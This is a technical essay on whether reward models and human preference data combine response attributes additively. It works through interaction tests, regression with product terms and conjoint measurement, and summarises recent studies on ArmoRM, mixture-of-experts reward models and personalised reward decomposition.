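Two yes-or-no attributes allow four kinds of response, and the rewards of those four are enough to check whether the two effects add up. Take correctness and the presence of a worked explanation. An analyst writes four answers to the same prompt, one for each combination, and a reward model scores them (the numbers are invented):

| | With explanation | Without explanation | Value of the explanation |
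|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Write $r(1,1)$ for the reward of the correct answer with an explanation, $r(1,0)$ for the correct answer without one, and so on. If the reward is additive, an explanation is worth the same in both rows, so

$$r(1,1) - r(1,0) - r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0.$$

Here the left side is 4 − 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. An explanation adds 1.5 more to a correct answer than to a wrong one, so no single value for explanations fits both rows.

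The test requires few assumptions. The prompt's constant $c(x)$ cancels because it appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. A nonlinear effect of a single attribute can't be mistaken for an interaction, because each attribute takes only two values. If an attribute has more levels, additivity requires the same expression to be zero for every choice of two levels of each attribute.

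A single set of four answers is weak evidence, because the two explanations will differ in wording as well as in the answer they support. The analyst should repeat the test on many prompts and look at the spread of the results as well as the average, because an interaction of +1.5 on half the prompts and −1.5 on the other half averages to zero.

With annotators instead of a reward model, the analyst can estimate the interaction from two sets of comparisons, because under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in rewards. The analyst could compare correct answers with wrong ones. At the rewards in the table, annotators would prefer the correct answer 97% of the time if both answers had explanations and 88% if neither did. Or the analyst could compare explained answers with unexplained ones. Annotators would then prefer the explained answer 88% of the time if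 both were correct and 62% if both were wrong. Both methods estimate the same interaction of 1.5, but with 100 judgements per comparison the standard error is 0.67 for the first and 0.37 for the second. Near-unanimous choices give little information about the size of a reward difference, so it's better to compare responses that differ in the less important attribute.

Ten yes-or-no attributes form 45 pairs. If the reward is additive and an analyst tests every pair at the usual 5% level, about two will look like interactions by chance. Counting interactions among three or more attributes, an unrestricted reward has 1,013 interaction terms, which is the 1,024 possible combinations minus the eleven numbers that define an additive reward. It makes sense to start with the pairs the analyst has some reason to suspect.

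### Product terms in a regression

Most preference datasets don't contain neat sets of four responses. The usual test adds a product to the regression:

$$r = c + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + w_{12}\, a_1 a_2.$$

For the table above, with $a_1$ for correctness and $a_2$ for the explanation, this gives $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $w_{12} = 1.5$. Adding the product term changes what the other coefficients mean. The 0.5 is now the value of an explanation for a wrong answer, so reading it as the general value of an explanation would underestimate that value.

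In a regression on pairs, the analyst should multiply the attribute values within each response and then subtract one product from the other. Multiplying the differences gives a different quantity. If two answers are both correct but only one has an explanation, the difference in correctness is zero, so the product of the differences is zero, even though the two responses' products differ by 1.

Adding an interaction term can't worsen a model's fit to the data it was fitted on, so a better fit to that data is no evidence of an interaction. The standard remedy is cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the pairs into five parts, fits the model on four, predicts the choices in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

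If adding a product term improves predictions on held-out pairs, that doesn't prove an interaction. Suppose longer responses tend to have more examples, and the reward for length levels off. The product of length and examples then resembles the square of length, so a regression without a squared term will fit the curve through the product. Including squares along with products reduces this risk. If products don't improve the predictions, there may be no interaction, or too few pairs to estimate it.

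### Interactions that depend on the scale

The interaction of 1.5 in the first table disappears if the rewards 4, 2, 0.5 and 0 become 3, 2, 1 and 0. The four responses keep the same order, but the interaction is now 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. Squaring the new rewards gives 9, 4, 1 and 0, with an interaction of +4. Taking the square roots of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead gives an interaction of −0.68. So a monotone rescaling, which preserves the order of all responses, can remove an interaction, create one or reverse its sign.

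This matters for reinforcement learning with a penalty, but not for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order. Bounded rating scales can also produce a negative interaction in the ratings even if the annotator's underlying preferences are additive, because a response that already has 9 points out of 10 can gain at most one more from any improvement.

Some interactions remain under every order-preserving rescaling of the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 3 if its tone is confident and 2 if hesitant, while a wrong answer earns 0 if confident and 1 if hesitant. A confident tone raises the reward for the correct answer and lowers it for the wrong one, and no such rescaling can reverse either effect.

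Conjoint measurement, a branch of mathematical psychology, deals with what an ordering alone can establish. Strong separability, the condition in Debreu's theorem, isn't enough when there are only two attributes. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey's theory of 1964 for that case relies on a further condition, called double cancellation. Write $(i,j)$ for a response with level $i$ of the first attribute and level $j$ of the second. The condition is that

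$$\text{if } (2,1) \succeq (1,2) \text{ and } (3,2) \succeq (2,3), \text{ then } (3,1) \succeq (1,3).$$

Every additive reward satisfies it. If the reward is $f(i) + g(j)$, the two premises are

$$f(2) + g(1) \ge f(1) + g(2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(3) + g(2) \ge f(2) + g(3).$$

Adding them and cancelling $f(2)$ and $g(2)$, which appear on both sides, leaves $f(3) + g(1) \ge f(1) + g(3)$.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) uses the following table in a proof, with all entries divided by ten. The attribute names are added here for illustration.

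| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Correctness 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Correctness 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

More correctness and more clarity always raise the score, but the ranking violates double cancellation. Since 3 is more than 2 and 8 is more than 7, double cancellation requires the 4 in the bottom left corner to be at least as large as the 6 in the top right. Because it is smaller, no sum of a correctness term and a clarity term can reproduce this ranking on any scale. The test requires at least three levels of each attribute, but it needs only rankings, not scores.

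### How badly a sum can fail

Kitch and Shah study evaluators who score several criteria and then give an overall score, as peer reviewers do. They assume only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. For some evaluators of this kind, they prove, an additive model stays wrong however much data the analyst collects. The proof covers linear models and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per criterion and pass the total through a final monotone function:

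$$F\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i)\Big).$$

The final function $F$ allows for any monotone rescaling. The result still holds if the model may also include products of the curves.

Kitch and Shah say this worst-case error is as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor, but the constant matters. With overall scores between 0 and 1, their proof guarantees only that the mean squared error is at least about 0.00005, a typical error of 0.7% of the scale. A second result shows that, for some evaluators, every generalised additive model puts at least a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order. In the proof that share is about 1 in 81, whereas random guessing gets half the pairs wrong. The true worst cases may be much worse than these lower bounds, but the theorems don't show that they are.

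The third result matters most to someone who wants to interpret coefficients. Suppose the overall score is 1 if both of two attributes are present and 0 otherwise, so that the attributes play identical roles. The sample contains one item with both attributes, one with only the first and three with only the second. A least-squares fit of $a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2$ minimises

$$(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2 + a_1^2 + 3a_2^2.$$

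Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2a_1 + a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 + 4a_2 = 1$, so $a_1 = 3/7$ and $a_2 = 1/7$. The first attribute looks three times as important as the second only because the sample has more items with the second attribute alone, and each of them pulls the second coefficient towards zero.

The size of this distortion depends partly on the missing constant term. If the regression has a constant and the sample also includes one item with neither attribute, the coefficients become 0.6 and 0.4. This better reflects what happens with reward models, where comparing responses to the same prompt has the same effect as including a constant. With equal numbers of all four kinds of item, both coefficients are 0.5.

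Regression coefficients can even reverse the true order of two attributes. Suppose an item scores 1/4 with only the first attribute, 0 with only the second and 1 with both. The first attribute is then worth more in every context. Alone, the first adds 1/4 and the second adds 0. When the other attribute is already present, the first adds 1 and the second adds 3/4. But if the sample has no items with only the second attribute, a regression without a constant gives the first a coefficient of 1/4 and the second a coefficient of 3/4.

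Kitch and Shah point out that this could have affected a 2023 study by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, but they don't show that it did. The study compared how much different groups of experts weighted novelty and feasibility in robot designs for NASA. On its 3,850 evaluations, a flexible model and a linear one predicted the overall scores equally well.

### Hotel ratings and peer reviews

Kitch and Shah developed that flexible model. It fits a function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases in any criterion, and it adds a penalty for distance from the nearest linear function. Cross-validation chooses the weight of the penalty. An infinite weight gives linear regression with non-negative coefficients, and a weight of zero removes the penalty, so the chosen weight works as an informal test of linearity. In simulations with linear preferences, cross-validation chose zero only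 3% of the time.

Kitch and Shah also simulated Leontief preferences, where the overall score depends only on the weakest criterion after weighting, using two criteria with five levels each. With 50 samples, linear regression's error in estimating the preference function was about 1.2 times that of the flexible model, and with 1,000 samples it was more than 13 times as large. Linear regression stopped improving at around 400 samples, while the flexible model continued to improve. The ratio at 1,000 samples was therefore high more because the flexible model's error had become small than because the linear model's error was large.

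The largest real datasets were hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, with 197,031 to 371,185 reviews each. Guests gave one to five stars overall and for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. On reviews from 2019, the squared prediction error was 0.245 for the linear model and 0.217 for the flexible model, a reduction of 12%. Much of this error is disagreement between guests who gave the same six ratings, which no function of those ratings can predict. After Kitch and Shah subtracted an estimate of this part, the error was 0.041 for the linear model and 0.013 for the flexible model, a reduction of 69%. An error of 0.041 means that the linear model was typically off by about 0.2 stars in the preference function.

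The hotel results are evidence against linearity, but they don't establish an interaction. In the learned function, with the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two noticeably increased the overall rating, while raising it from four to five did almost nothing. A sum of curves could fit that pattern, but Kitch and Shah compared their model with linear regression, not with a sum of curves.

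Their analysis of peer reviews addresses interactions. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. In the function learned from 75,859 reviews, one more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points if the other criteria stood at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 if they stood at 3 or 4. A penalty of zero did best in cross-validation, and the purely linear model had the worst held-out error of all the settings. Rescaling may still be able to remove this interaction, because a sum passed through an upward-bending curve would produce the same pattern.

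On reviews from 2023 to 2025, the flexible model lowered squared prediction error by only 1.8% to 4.5%, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

Kitch and Shah also compared human reviewers with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on about 28,000 reviews from each. GPT-4o was much more consistent in turning criterion scores into overall ratings. The part of its ratings that no function of the criterion scores could explain was 0.32 squared points, against 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for people. Its function was also closer to the human one, with a typical gap of 1.0 points on the ten-point scale, against 2.3 for Llama.

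GPT-4o's curve for presentation, however, changed shape with the other scores. With the other two criteria at 2, each further point for presentation added less than the one before, and with them at 3, each added more. People's curves were close to straight in both cases. In an additive function, this curve keeps the same shape whatever the other scores are, so the change suggests an interaction in GPT-4o's ratings. Kitch and Shah are cautious about this because GPT-4o used only part of the scale. Still, anyone training a reward model on an AI judge's verdicts should test those verdicts for interactions separately, even if human ratings of the same material look additive.

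### Linear against quadratic preferences

A second paper from 2026 supports simple models. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues study how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, assuming that each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. To check how much this assumption matters, they fitted a linear and a quadratic model to each person's choices in four datasets. The choices were about which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom to save in trolley problems (Moral Machine) and which language model response is better (Community Alignment).

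| Dataset | People | Choices per person | Held-out accuracy, linear / quadratic | Log loss, linear / quadratic | Welfare regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% / 89.1% | 0.285 / 0.263 | 1.1% |
| Food donation | 19 | 45 | 79.5% / 77.6% | 0.447 / 0.542 | 0.9% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 60.1% / 58.6% | 1.005 / 2.024 | 1.7% |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% / 77.3% | 0.512 / 0.544 | 4.0% |

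Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.69. The quadratic model did better on both accuracy and log loss only for kidneys, where it improved predictions for 56 of the 77 people. On Community Alignment it was more accurate but had a worse log loss, which means its mistakes were more confident.

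Welfare regret measures how much total utility is lost by using the simpler model. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated it by treating the quadratic utilities as the truth and deciding every comparison by the average of the linear utilities. The loss was at most 4%. On kidneys it was about 1%, because the two models rarely disagreed about which option was better on average, and the options differed little in utility when they did.

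These results provide limited evidence about interactions. The quadratic model adds the square of each feature but no products of different features, so both it and the linear model are additive, and comparing them only tests whether the effects of individual features are linear or curved. The welfare regret has the same limit. It also covers only choices between options already in the data, so it doesn't measure the loss when an optimiser searches for new options that score well.

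Wojtowicz and colleagues tested true product terms only on the Moral Machine data, where the model with products was less accurate than the linear one (58.1% against 60.1%). But 20 features have 190 pairwise products, and each person made only about 69 choices. Even the linear model had a log loss of 1.005, worse than predicting 50% every time. There was too little data to estimate 20 linear coefficients well, so this test can't show whether the 190 interactions exist.

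The kidney data allow a better check, because 23% of the questions were repeats. People changed their answer on 6.9% of these, so no model of an individual could be right more than 93.1% of the time. The quadratic model reached 92.5% and the linear one 89.9%. This leaves little room for interactions to improve accuracy, although both models' scores may be too high because the same question could appear in both the training and test data.

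### Weak features in HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, draw a stronger conclusion from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset of pairwise choices. They argue that features with weak individual effects still shape preferences by interacting. The features are a response's length, toxicity, similarity in meaning to the prompt, and whether it refuses the request. Each differs little between preferred and rejected responses. For example, preferred responses are on average only about three words longer, and 72 to 73% of responses in each group contain refusals.

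Oprea and Bâra added the four features to reward models that otherwise saw only the text. They report performance as AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For the best of their ten models:

| Model | AUC | Gain over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.74 | – |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 0.02 |
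| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Oprea and Bâra note that all four features together help more than any one of them, but that would also be true if their effects were additive. The separate gains in AUC sum to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10, which suggests that the features partly duplicate one another. This doesn't rule out interactions, since gains in AUC needn't add up even for an additive reward.

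Their model contains an interaction term, which multiplies the features by the network's internal representation of the text. But they never removed this term to see whether performance fell. The term also has no products of one feature with another, such as length times toxicity. So the experiment doesn't test the claim. A direct test would be to fit the model with and without the interaction term and compare the two on held-out pairs.

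Weak average effects don't settle the question either, because additive and non-additive rewards can both produce them. In the earlier example of the confident tone, confidence adds 1 to a correct answer and takes 1 from a wrong one. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear regression gives confidence a coefficient of zero, and correctness alone explains 80% of the variation in the reward. This is the kind of interaction that Oprea and Bâra have in mind. But suppose instead that the reward is correctness minus half of length, both in standard deviations, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5. Length then has zero correlation with the reward, although the reward is additive and every extra word lowers it.

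### Why large interactions can leave small errors

Leontief preferences involve an extreme interaction, because improving one criterion adds nothing while the other is lower, but a sum still describes them fairly well. For example, suppose two equally weighted criteria are scored from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally common, and the overall score is the lower of the two. The best linear function adds 0.5 for each point on either criterion and explains 74% of the variation in the overall score. The best sum of two curves, one for each criterion, explains 78%, and a linear function with one product term explains 93%.

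The linear function does this well because each criterion still raises the overall score on average. Its typical error is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is smaller than the noise of 0.2 in Kitch and Shah's simulations. A perfect model would remove all of the error in the estimated preference function, but would lower the squared prediction error only by about a quarter, from 0.054 to 0.040. In the hotel ratings, too, the gain was small for prediction and large for estimating the function. The worst-case theorems are therefore consistent with the mild average results, since an additive model's error never disappears for some preferences but is often small for typical items in the datasets.

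The average does not show where the errors are. If the two criteria score 5 and 1, the linear function predicts 2.2 when the true value is 1. Such uneven scores are rare in data where responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the other, so they hardly affect the measured fit. They matter much more if a policy trained on the sum learns to produce responses that score this way.

Sample size decides which model predicts better. In a linear regression, estimating $p$ extra coefficients from $N$ scores adds roughly $p\sigma^2/N$ to the squared prediction error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the extra terms truly explain an amount $V$ of the variance, they improve predictions only if

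$$N > \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{V}.$$

For example, ten attributes have 45 pairwise products. If the variance these products explain is one fortieth of the noise variance, including them improves predictions only when the analyst has more than 45 × 40 = 1,800 scores. An analyst with binary choices instead of scores would need more of them. A linear model fitted to 50 choices per person can easily predict better than a flexible one even when the person's preferences contain real interactions, but with 300,000 hotel reviews the flexible model can predict better because of interactions too small to matter to anyone.

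Fully flexible models need far more data as the number of attributes grows. Kitch and Shah's error bound for their estimator shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of criteria. Halving that bound takes about four times as much data with two criteria, but about a thousand times as much with ten. Their results on real data mostly fit this pattern. Cross-validation chose a weight of zero or close to it for all the hotel and conference data, and an exactly linear model for the smallest dataset, which had 89 evaluations. An exception is a group of 3,042 evaluations of the robot designs, which also got a weight of zero.

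The result of comparing a linear model with a flexible one therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the preferences. An estimate of the interaction in units of reward, with an error bar, is more useful than knowing which model did better. Interactions are easier to measure in a reward model than in people, because the model gives the same score every time and more scores are easy to obtain. A researcher can then use the four-response test on the lopsided combinations of attributes that ordinary preference data rarely contain.

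## Letting the weights vary by prompt and by person

When one set of weights fits badly, researchers usually keep the sum but let the weights vary with the prompt or the person judging. For example, people want rudeness when they ask a chatbot to roast them but not when they ask about a tax return, and a politeness weight that depends on the prompt can fit both cases.

This repair can't fix every failure of additivity. All responses to a prompt share the same weights, so within one prompt the reward is still a sum, and the four-response test from the last section must still give zero. Prompt-dependent weights can capture that confidence matters more in medical questions than in small talk, but not that it raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong answer to the same question.

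### ArmoRM and its gate

ArmoRM, the model with 19 attribute scores, is the best-known example. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it because they considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and for little in a maths problem. The model computes a reward in four steps:

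1. A language model with 8 billion parameters processes the prompt and response, and a linear layer turns its final internal state into 19 scores. This layer comes from a regression on ratings in eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They include human ratings of correctness and verbosity, GPT-4's ratings of honesty, and labels for safety.
2. A correction for length subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from every score, $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$. Each $\lambda_i$ is the value that makes the rank correlation between $r_i'$ and verbosity zero on a reference dataset.
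3. A small network called the gate takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which doesn't depend on the response, and outputs 19 weights. None is negative, and they sum to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum, $R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate last, on ten datasets of pairwise choices, with everything else frozen.

Suppose only helpfulness and safety matter. In this invented example, response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while response B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, A wins by 0.84 to 0.45. If the prompt is risky and the gate sets the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, B wins by 0.80 to 0.42.

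The gate's outputs are not the whole list of attribute values, because the length correction adds a term. Written out, the reward is

$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

Most of the scores rise with verbosity, so most of the $\lambda_i$ are positive and the model subtracts points for verbosity, at a rate that changes with the prompt. A score that is uncorrelated with length can still give length a nonzero weight. If good answers tend to be longer, a score can be uncorrelated with length only if it penalises length among equally good answers, as in the last section's example of correctness minus half of length.

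On RewardBench, ArmoRM did much better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from which its language model came:

| RewardBench category | Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference datasets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which has fixed weights, scored 89.3 on the same measure. The gain of 5.4 points can't be attributed to the gate alone, because ArmoRM also had new ratings, new pairwise data and the length correction. The comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, which would show what the gate adds.

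The gate also makes the model's internals harder to analyze. For analyses that need one reward direction, Nadaf's software uses the plain average of the 19 scoring directions. Nadaf warns that this is an approximation, because the direction that determines the reward differs for each prompt.

### Routing weights and contributions

Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped that a developer could learn, for example, that a high score was 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Gate weights don't provide such percentages, because even an attribute with a large weight adds nothing to a response's lead over the alternative if the response scores no better on that attribute.

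This problem is worse in models whose scores have no names. ArmoRM is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which a gate, or router, weights the outputs of several scorers, called experts. Its experts have names because they were trained on attribute ratings. These ratings are expensive, so later models train their experts on pairwise choices instead, and researchers then try to work out what each expert does.

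The experts in a mixture may not specialise much. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture of five experts on Reddit data covering academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. The router gave all experts almost equal weight, and an expert was no better on its supposed topic than the average expert. They then added three training penalties, for spreading a prompt's weight over many experts, for leaving experts unused, and for correlation between experts' judgements. With these penalties, the experts covered all four topics and beat the average expert by 5.6 percentage points on their own topics, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

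But "cooking" is not an attribute of a response. It says when an expert has influence, not what the expert rewards. The same team addressed this in *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), where they define expert $k$'s *contribution contrast* between responses $A$ and $B$ as

$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big],$$

the routing weight times the difference between the expert's two scores. These contributions sum exactly to the difference in reward. The equivalent for houses is price times quantity: rooms may be expensive, but they can't explain why one three-room house costs more than another.

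Suppose the router gives one expert 70% of the weight and another 30%. The first scores A higher by 0.1, and the second scores B higher by 1.0. Their weighted contributions to A's score minus B's are +0.07 and −0.30, so B scores higher overall even though the expert with most of the weight scores A higher.

To name an expert, the researchers took the ten pairs with its largest contributions in either direction and had a language model describe what they had in common. The descriptions now refer to responses, as in "Concise, specific recommendations rather than lengthy lists or explanations." They also applied the three training penalties to contributions instead of routing weights. To test the selection method, they chose top-ranked pairs from the same Reddit-trained model in three ways:

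| Pairs selected by | Expert agrees with full model | Expert agrees with people | Removing expert flips the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 64.2% | 8.3% |
| Difference in expert's scores | 85.6% | 64.9% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 78.9% | 7.9% |

The first column favours contributions partly by construction, because a large contribution pulls the total in its own direction. Agreement can also be misleadingly high. It was 99.8% without any penalties, because the experts were nearly identical and removing one almost never mattered. Removing an expert tests influence more directly, and the three methods were about equal on that test.

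The evidence for the descriptions themselves is better. On new Reddit pairs, the rank correlation between an expert's contributions and a language model's judgement of whether the pair fitted the description was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the earlier sparse model with descriptions based on routing weights. Human annotators also rated the contribution-based descriptions highest. But the descriptions are still approximate, even though the split into contributions is exact. A correlation of 0.42 is far from a complete account of an expert, and in a model trained on a larger dataset, three of the 20 experts received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints."

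### A pooled weight that describes nobody

Weights may also differ between people. Suppose half the annotators value bluntness at +1 and the other half at −1, and everyone compares a blunt response with one that is a unit less blunt but otherwise identical. The first group prefers the blunt response 73% of the time and the second 27%. In the pooled data it wins

$$\tfrac12(0.73) + \tfrac12(0.27) = 50\%$$

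of the time, so the pooled weight on bluntness is zero. A developer would conclude that nobody cares about bluntness, when in fact everybody does. More data from the same people would only make the zero more precise.

A better reward function can't fix this. In the example, a model that is given each annotator's group can reach an average log loss of 0.58, while a model that is given only the text can't get below 0.69, the loss from always predicting 50%. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *MiCRo* that if a population consists of groups with different average preferences, any single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no choice of reward removes. Their model uses several reward functions with weights that depend on the prompt, which helps if different groups ask different questions. If blunt and gentle people type the same prompts, this model also predicts 50%, and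 only information about the person can help.

When the groups are unequal in size, pooling can also make a linear reward look as if it has diminishing returns. Suppose 60% of annotators like bluntness, with a weight of 1, and 40% dislike it, with a weight of −1. The pooled log-odds for a difference of one unit are 0.19, close to the average weight of 0.2. For a difference of three units, they are 0.37, or only 0.12 per unit, even though every annotator's reward is linear.

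Pooling people's comparisons is more like taking a vote than averaging their values. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the value of a response by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average effect is +1.2, but if users choose the response that is better for them, the mention loses 80% of comparisons and gets a negative weight.

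Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators' choices depend on something the reward model isn't given, the learned reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, a response's average chance of beating the alternatives. The hidden factor can be the annotators' instructions as well as their personalities. HH-RLHF combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, so fitting a single weight on refusals to the whole dataset mixes two sets of instructions.

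### Components of preference

A reward model can account for differences between people by giving each person their own weights on a shared set of reward directions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this a decomposed reward model in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They ran 550,000 preference pairs through a frozen model and subtracted the internal state for each rejected response from the state for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction $w_i$ can serve as a reward head, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of the first 100. A few of the person's choices determine the weights, and heads that predict those choices well get more weight.

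Luo and colleagues tested this on RPR, a dataset in which the better response depends on a stated criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. With five examples per criterion, a small model's accuracy rose from 71.4% with a single trained head to 90.0% with the components. But 100 random directions, with weights set in the same way, reached 84.8%. On RewardBench, with 15 examples per category, accuracy was 73.3% for the single head, 81.4% for the components and 78.7% for random directions. Most of the gain therefore came from reweighting a large set of directions, so it is weak evidence that the components correspond to separate human values.

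There are other reasons for doubt. The components would be exactly the same if every annotator had made the opposite choice in every pair, because reversing all the differences leaves their variation unchanged. The components therefore mostly describe how responses differ, and which differences matter has to be learned from the person's few examples. The paper argues that preference learning resembles principal component analysis, which looks for directions of greatest variance. But for small scores and differences that average to zero, the objective it starts from favours directions of *least* variance. Components at right angles are also poorly suited to attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, which nearly coincide. Luo and colleagues found heads that did well on particular criteria, but head 9 was best at both humour and user-friendliness, and they didn't examine each head to see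 what it represented.

### A shared term and a personal term

RPR tests criteria, not people. Reward Basis Decomposition, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tests whether real people's weights differ in ways a model can learn. The reward of user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a frozen reward model's internal state, and the columns of $V$ are shared reward directions. The weights $\bar w$ are common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a population reward, so the resulting loss in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

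Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, so a single direction can represent two people who want opposite things, as in the disagreement about bluntness. LoRe, an earlier method, can't do this because its weights must be at least zero and sum to 1. With one direction, LoRe was right 51% of the time on simulated users and Reward Basis Decomposition 89%. LoRe needed two directions to catch up. ArmoRM's gate has the same restriction on its weights. When Wang, Mu and colleagues readjusted the gate using 50 examples from RPR, ArmoRM's accuracy on the humour criterion stayed at 14%. Reversing the sign of its reward would have given 86%.

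Eldagla and colleagues first checked that their method could find known personal preferences. They simulated 60 users with different likes and dislikes, who judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. In one run, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of new choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat a randomly chosen other user's by 40 percentage points. They also planted two opposed groups in the response data of PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it.

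They then applied the method to real choices from 1,029 users in PRISM and 200 of the users in Community Alignment (with a median of 225 pairs each). A user's own direction was no better than another user's. On Community Alignment, the population direction was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, but removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Neither removing the penalty that keeps personal terms small nor keeping only users with at least 250 pairs made a difference. For 60 new users, personal terms fitted to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, though with wide error bars.

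People may still want different things. The planted groups had strong, exactly opposite preferences, and Eldagla and colleagues note that the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently. The frozen model may also have lost some of the relevant information, since it was trained to learn a single reward for everyone.

However, an experiment with people supports the same conclusion. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the models fine-tuned on PRISM to a generic model and to one with a description of the user in its prompt. But fine-tuning on a participant's own ratings was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training does so well partly because people with different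 preferences also ask different things, so a pooled model can learn some of the variation between people from their prompts.

A formatting error can make evidence for personalisation look stronger than it is, as happened with LoRe. Its released code formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

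### What remains of additivity

If the weights may be any function of the prompt, typical preference data can't contradict the additive model. With one pair per prompt, length alone can explain every choice between responses of different lengths, if its weight is positive where the longer response won and negative where it lost. With scores instead of choices, 19 free weights and a constant can generally fit any rewards for 20 responses to the same prompt, so testing the model takes at least 21 responses. Weights that vary by person raise the same problem, since eight weights per person can fit almost any five choices that person makes.

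The model can be tested because it restricts how the weights vary. ArmoRM uses a single gating network to produce the weights for all prompts, so it can fail on new ones. A natural test compares fixed and varying weights on held-out prompts. Shen and colleagues did something close to this with HelpSteer2, after adding a note to each prompt about which attribute to judge. Letting the mixture's weights depend on the prompt improved accuracy slightly, from 76.0% to 78.3%, although that version also had 250 extra examples for training its router. An ordinary single reward reached 76.3%.

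Better prediction still doesn't show that a weight means what its label suggests. A useful check is to score one prompt's responses with the weights for an unrelated prompt, just as Eldagla and colleagues scored one user's choices with another user's direction. If accuracy stays the same, the variation in the weights is noise or irrelevant to the choices.

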